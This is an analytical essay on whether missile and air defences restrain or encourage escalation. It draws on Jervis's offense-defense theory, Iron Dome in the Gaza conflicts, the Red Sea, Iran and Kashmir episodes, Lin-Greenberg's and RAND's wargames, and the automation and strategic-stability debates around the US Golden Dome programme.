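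| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can still succeed | Very stable |

Critics doubted that anyone could tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis took the objection seriously and added examples. Criminals can wear bulletproof vests. Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences covering the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem obviously defensive because they have to wait for aircraft to come to them.

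He still thought the distinction worked for some weapons. A purely defensive weapon can keep an enemy out of a state's territory but can't enter the enemy's, and the clearest sign of one is that it can't move. A sentry gun bolted to a post passes this test, but Phalanx doesn't clearly pass because it moves with its ship. How much a weapon does without a person doesn't affect whether it passes.

### What interception does to each side's incentives

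Suppose a country fires 100 missiles at a neighbour whose defences stop 90 of them. Fewer people die than if all 100 had got through, and the neighbour's leaders have more time to decide how to respond and face less public pressure to retaliate.

Leaders who expect before a war that their defenses will stop 90 of every 100 missiles may be readier to start it or to keep it going. Their opponent also has a reason to build more missiles, since it now needs to fire 1,000 to land 100.

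The 90% rate holds only until the interceptors run out. A defender that has 100 interceptors and fires one at each missile has none left for any missiles after the first 100.

| Missiles fired | Get through if interceptors never run out | Get through if there are 100 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 110 |
| 400 | 40 | 310 |

When the defender has a limited stock of interceptors, doubling the number of incoming missiles multiplies the hits by 11. The attacker therefore gains a great deal from extra missiles, and the defender has a strong reason to destroy launchers before they fire, which can mean striking first.

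Cost can make this worse. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) reports that warships in the Red Sea defeated hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times more than their targets. By Jervis's dollar test, the attacker has a large advantage. But the test omits the value of what the interceptor protects, and a destroyer with its crew is worth far more than any missile it fires.

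### Iron Dome and Israel's decisions in Gaza

Gaza is the obvious place to look for these effects, because Israel fought there before and after Iron Dome entered service in 2011.

| Fighting in Gaza | Iron Dome in service? | Ground invasion? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | No | Yes | About three weeks |
| 2012 | Yes | No | 8 days |
| 2014 | Yes | Yes | 50 days |
| 2021 | Yes | No | 11 days |
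| From October 2023 | Yes | Yes | About two years to the October 2025 ceasefire |

The best example of a defensive system limiting escalation is the 2012 Gaza conflict. Israel called up tens of thousands of reservists but agreed to a ceasefire without sending them into Gaza. Its military said that Iron Dome had stopped about 85% of the rockets it tried to intercept, though outside critics, including the American physicist Theodore Postol, thought the real rate was much lower. Israeli leaders plausibly found it easier to stop because few Israelis had died, but Egypt and the United States were also pressing for a ceasefire.

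Israel invaded Gaza in 2008–09 but not in 2012, even though rockets and mortars killed about four people in Israel in the first conflict and six in the second. The number of deaths alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. But Palestinian groups fired far more rockets per day in 2012, and the toll could have been much higher without Iron Dome. Nobody knows how the Israeli government would have responded to those extra deaths, so we can't tell whether Iron Dome helped prevent an invasion.

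Israel invaded Gaza in 2014 despite having Iron Dome, and gave Hamas's tunnels under the border as a main reason. Its 2023 invasion followed a ground attack that killed about 1,200 people. Iron Dome can't stop attackers who come through a tunnel or a fence, so it may have made rockets a weaker reason to invade without affecting the other reasons.

Israel also bombed Gaza in all five rounds. Having few casualties at home may encourage restraint, but it could also let Israel keep bombing without much public pressure to stop. The 50 days of fighting in 2014 fit that second explanation, but the eight days in 2012 and the 11 in 2021 don't. Five cases that differ so much can't show which effect is larger.

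### The Red Sea, Iran and Kashmir

On 9 January 2024 the Houthis launched 18 drones and three missiles toward ships in the Red Sea. American and British forces shot them all down, and nobody was hurt. Two days later the United States and Britain began bombing Yemen and hit more than 60 targets. Interception didn't prevent retaliation in this case. The two governments were responding to weeks of attacks on merchant ships, most of which had no warship alongside, so defending their own ships didn't remove all their reasons to strike. They might have struck sooner or harder if the Houthis had sunk a destroyer.

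A failed defence later that month gives a rough comparison. On 28 January a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. The United States then struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. It had responded much less forcefully to more than 150 earlier attacks on its forces in the region since October, none of which had killed a soldier by enemy fire. The attackers and their methods were similar, and the main difference was the deaths, so this is some of the better evidence that stopping a weapon can limit escalation. But the earlier attacks had also made the United States less patient, so the deaths may not fully explain the larger response.

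The June 2025 war between Israel and Iran is evidence of both effects. Israel attacked first, knowing that Iran would retaliate with ballistic missiles. Iran fired more than 500, and Israel said it had intercepted about 86% of those it tried to stop. Israel's missile defences probably made starting the war look less dangerous, although Israel also feared Iran's nuclear programme and saw a chance to strike while Iran was weak.

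The war then ended with an attack that did little harm. After American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. President Trump said that 13 were shot down and nobody was hurt. The Pentagon later confirmed that one hit the base. Trump announced a ceasefire within hours of the attack. Interception helped limit the harm, but Iran had also given warning and few aircraft were at the base. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning. Iran seems to have wanted a way to end the fighting, and a leader who wants one can choose an attack that the other side is likely to stop.

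The calm lasted eight months, until the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The air defences of ships like USS Spruance supported that offensive, but it isn't clear that the United States would have stayed out of the war without those defences.

In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India bombed sites in Pakistan on 7 May. Pakistan shot down Indian jets, and India later admitted losses without giving a number. Each side then launched drones and missiles at the other, and India said its air defences had stopped most of those aimed at it. By 10 May the two countries were striking each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

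Effective air defences may have kept the damage low enough for India and Pakistan to both stop fighting and claim success. But the fighting intensified while the defences were intercepting attacks, and they became a reason for further strikes when India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars. Both countries also have nuclear weapons, and Washington was pressing them to stop. Either fact could explain why the war was short.

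### What wargames add

Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, which played through the same crisis with one detail changed. Each team acted as an American military planning cell during a territorial dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and Dakastan, an American ally. In every game, Katunia used a surface-to-air missile to shoot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four teams were told that it was a Predator drone, while the other three were told that it was a crewed aircraft and that all four people aboard had died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

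None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. Two wanted to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third wanted to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

The split is hard to dismiss as luck, even with only seven games. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three with a crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.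 So deaths don't seem to fully explain the difference.

Real crises have followed the same pattern. Russia publicly ignored Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later.

These results are relevant to automated air defence because an anti-aircraft missile started each fictional crisis. A system that automatically fires at drones seems less likely to provoke a war than one that automatically fires at crewed aircraft. This difference supports the European Parliament's idea of requiring a human decision before firing on aircraft with people inside. It also makes misidentification more worrying, since a gun that misidentifies a crewed jet as a missile would cause the more dangerous kind of incident instead of the milder one.

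However, Lin-Greenberg didn't vary whether a person or a computer had fired the missile, so his games don't show whether a government would be more forgiving if its rival blamed a software error. His players had also just lost a reconnaissance aircraft, which is different from having just stopped an attack on a city. They were Americans with military experience, and elected leaders might worry more about public opinion than they did.

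Restraint after a loss can encourage more incidents. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. Vercesi (2026) reports in *The Remote Revolution* that Lin-Greenberg contrasted an "escalation control effect" with a "moral hazard effect" in a February 2026 talk. Moral hazard is an economists' term for taking more risks when protected from the consequences. Missile shields raise a similar worry.

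The American research organisation RAND tested autonomy more directly in a wargame described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and they changed the settings to signal resolve. The systems' speed then led to escalation the players hadn't intended. RAND also warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

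This was one exploratory game, so it shows that fast autonomous systems can cause accidental escalation but not how often. It also covered autonomous systems in general, and a gun that can hit only targets within a few kilometres has fewer ways to widen a war than an autonomous strike drone. A navy that switched its ship guns to automatic as a signal would have to tell the other side, which can't see the setting.

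### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield in January 2025 to protect against every kind of missile attack, including from Russia and China. The current plan starts with a narrower goal. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said the priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders.

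The Pentagon plans to connect existing defences by 2028 and add newer technology, such as lasers and better sensors, by 2035. It is also developing interceptors that would orbit the Earth and hit missiles soon after launch. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for these interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027.

Money may limit the plan more than anything Russia or China says. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would fully carry out Trump's order. That system is probably larger than the one Guetlein costed. The Senate majority leader has indicated that Trump is unlikely to get the extra $18 billion he requested for 2027. In August the programme's leader warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding a priority (Novelly, 2026, *‘There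 is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*).

Officials expect Golden Dome to become more automated as an attack develops. Guetlein said its command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime but can move toward "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. The first large tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in command and control.

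The orbiting interceptors create the strongest pressure to automate. Each can reach a missile only while the missile's engines are burning and the interceptor is passing within range. In an attack with hundreds of launches, nobody would have time to approve every shot. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme, accept this but ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take by itself, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change. They want officials to write and rehearse those rules before fielding any interceptors.

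One proposal is to learn from Israel's civil defence command, whose system can warn people of incoming rockets within seconds without waiting for a person. The comparison is useful but limited. People can leave the shelter after a false warning, but an interceptor that mistook a space rocket for a missile could destroy another country's satellite or kill its astronauts, possibly during a crisis. The 1987 American law on human decisions in missile defence might prevent this if it still applies, but a commander could perhaps satisfy it by approving automatic fire for a whole attack.

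Russia and China reject the claim that Golden Dome, the US missile shield, is defensive. In a joint statement in May 2025, they accused the United States of seeking the ability to destroy their nuclear forces in a first strike and then stop a "radically weakened retaliatory strike" with the shield (Liang, 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*). A year later, they called the project "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses ‘clear threat’ to stability*).

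A missile defence helps its owner most after the owner has struck first. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and the United States can stop 90% of them. Ten would still get through, which is enough to deter almost anyone. But if an American first strike destroyed 80 of the missiles on the ground, only 20 could be fired back, and two would get through. Jervis made the same point in 1978, writing that when two countries deter each other by threatening each other's cities, a defence of those cities counts as offensive. A country that no longer fears retaliation can use threats to change things in its favour.

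The charge has weaknesses. Russia defends Moscow with its own interceptors, and China has tested one too, although neither has announced a shield on the American scale. Angus King, a senator from Maine, doubts that Golden Dome could affordably stop hundreds or thousands of missiles. If he is right, a full Russian attack would still overwhelm it. But the fear that it could stop a weakened retaliation would remain, because such a retaliation would involve far fewer missiles, and China has a smaller arsenal than Russia.

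The United States and Russia recognised a link between offensive and defensive arms in the preamble to New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty, which expired in February 2026. They agreed there only that each kind of weapon affects the other, not that missile defences were offensive. *The end of nuclear arms control?*, from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, criticises Russia and China for calling this link a central principle without citing any international document that establishes it, but the New START preamble is one such document.

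Guetlein's announced narrower priority might reassure Moscow and Beijing a little, since a shield sized for North Korea wouldn't stop a large attack. But they also have to plan for what the shield could become by 2035. According to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* (2026), American forces deployed overseas could also receive the command system for defending the homeland.

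A limit that rivals could verify would probably reassure them more than the defensive label does. A limit on location like the ABM Treaty's would do little to constrain interceptors that orbit the Earth, so a new agreement would have to cap their number or restore the treaty's ban on them. Neither side is close to negotiating one, and the Pentagon has refused even to brief the Congressional Budget Office on the design.
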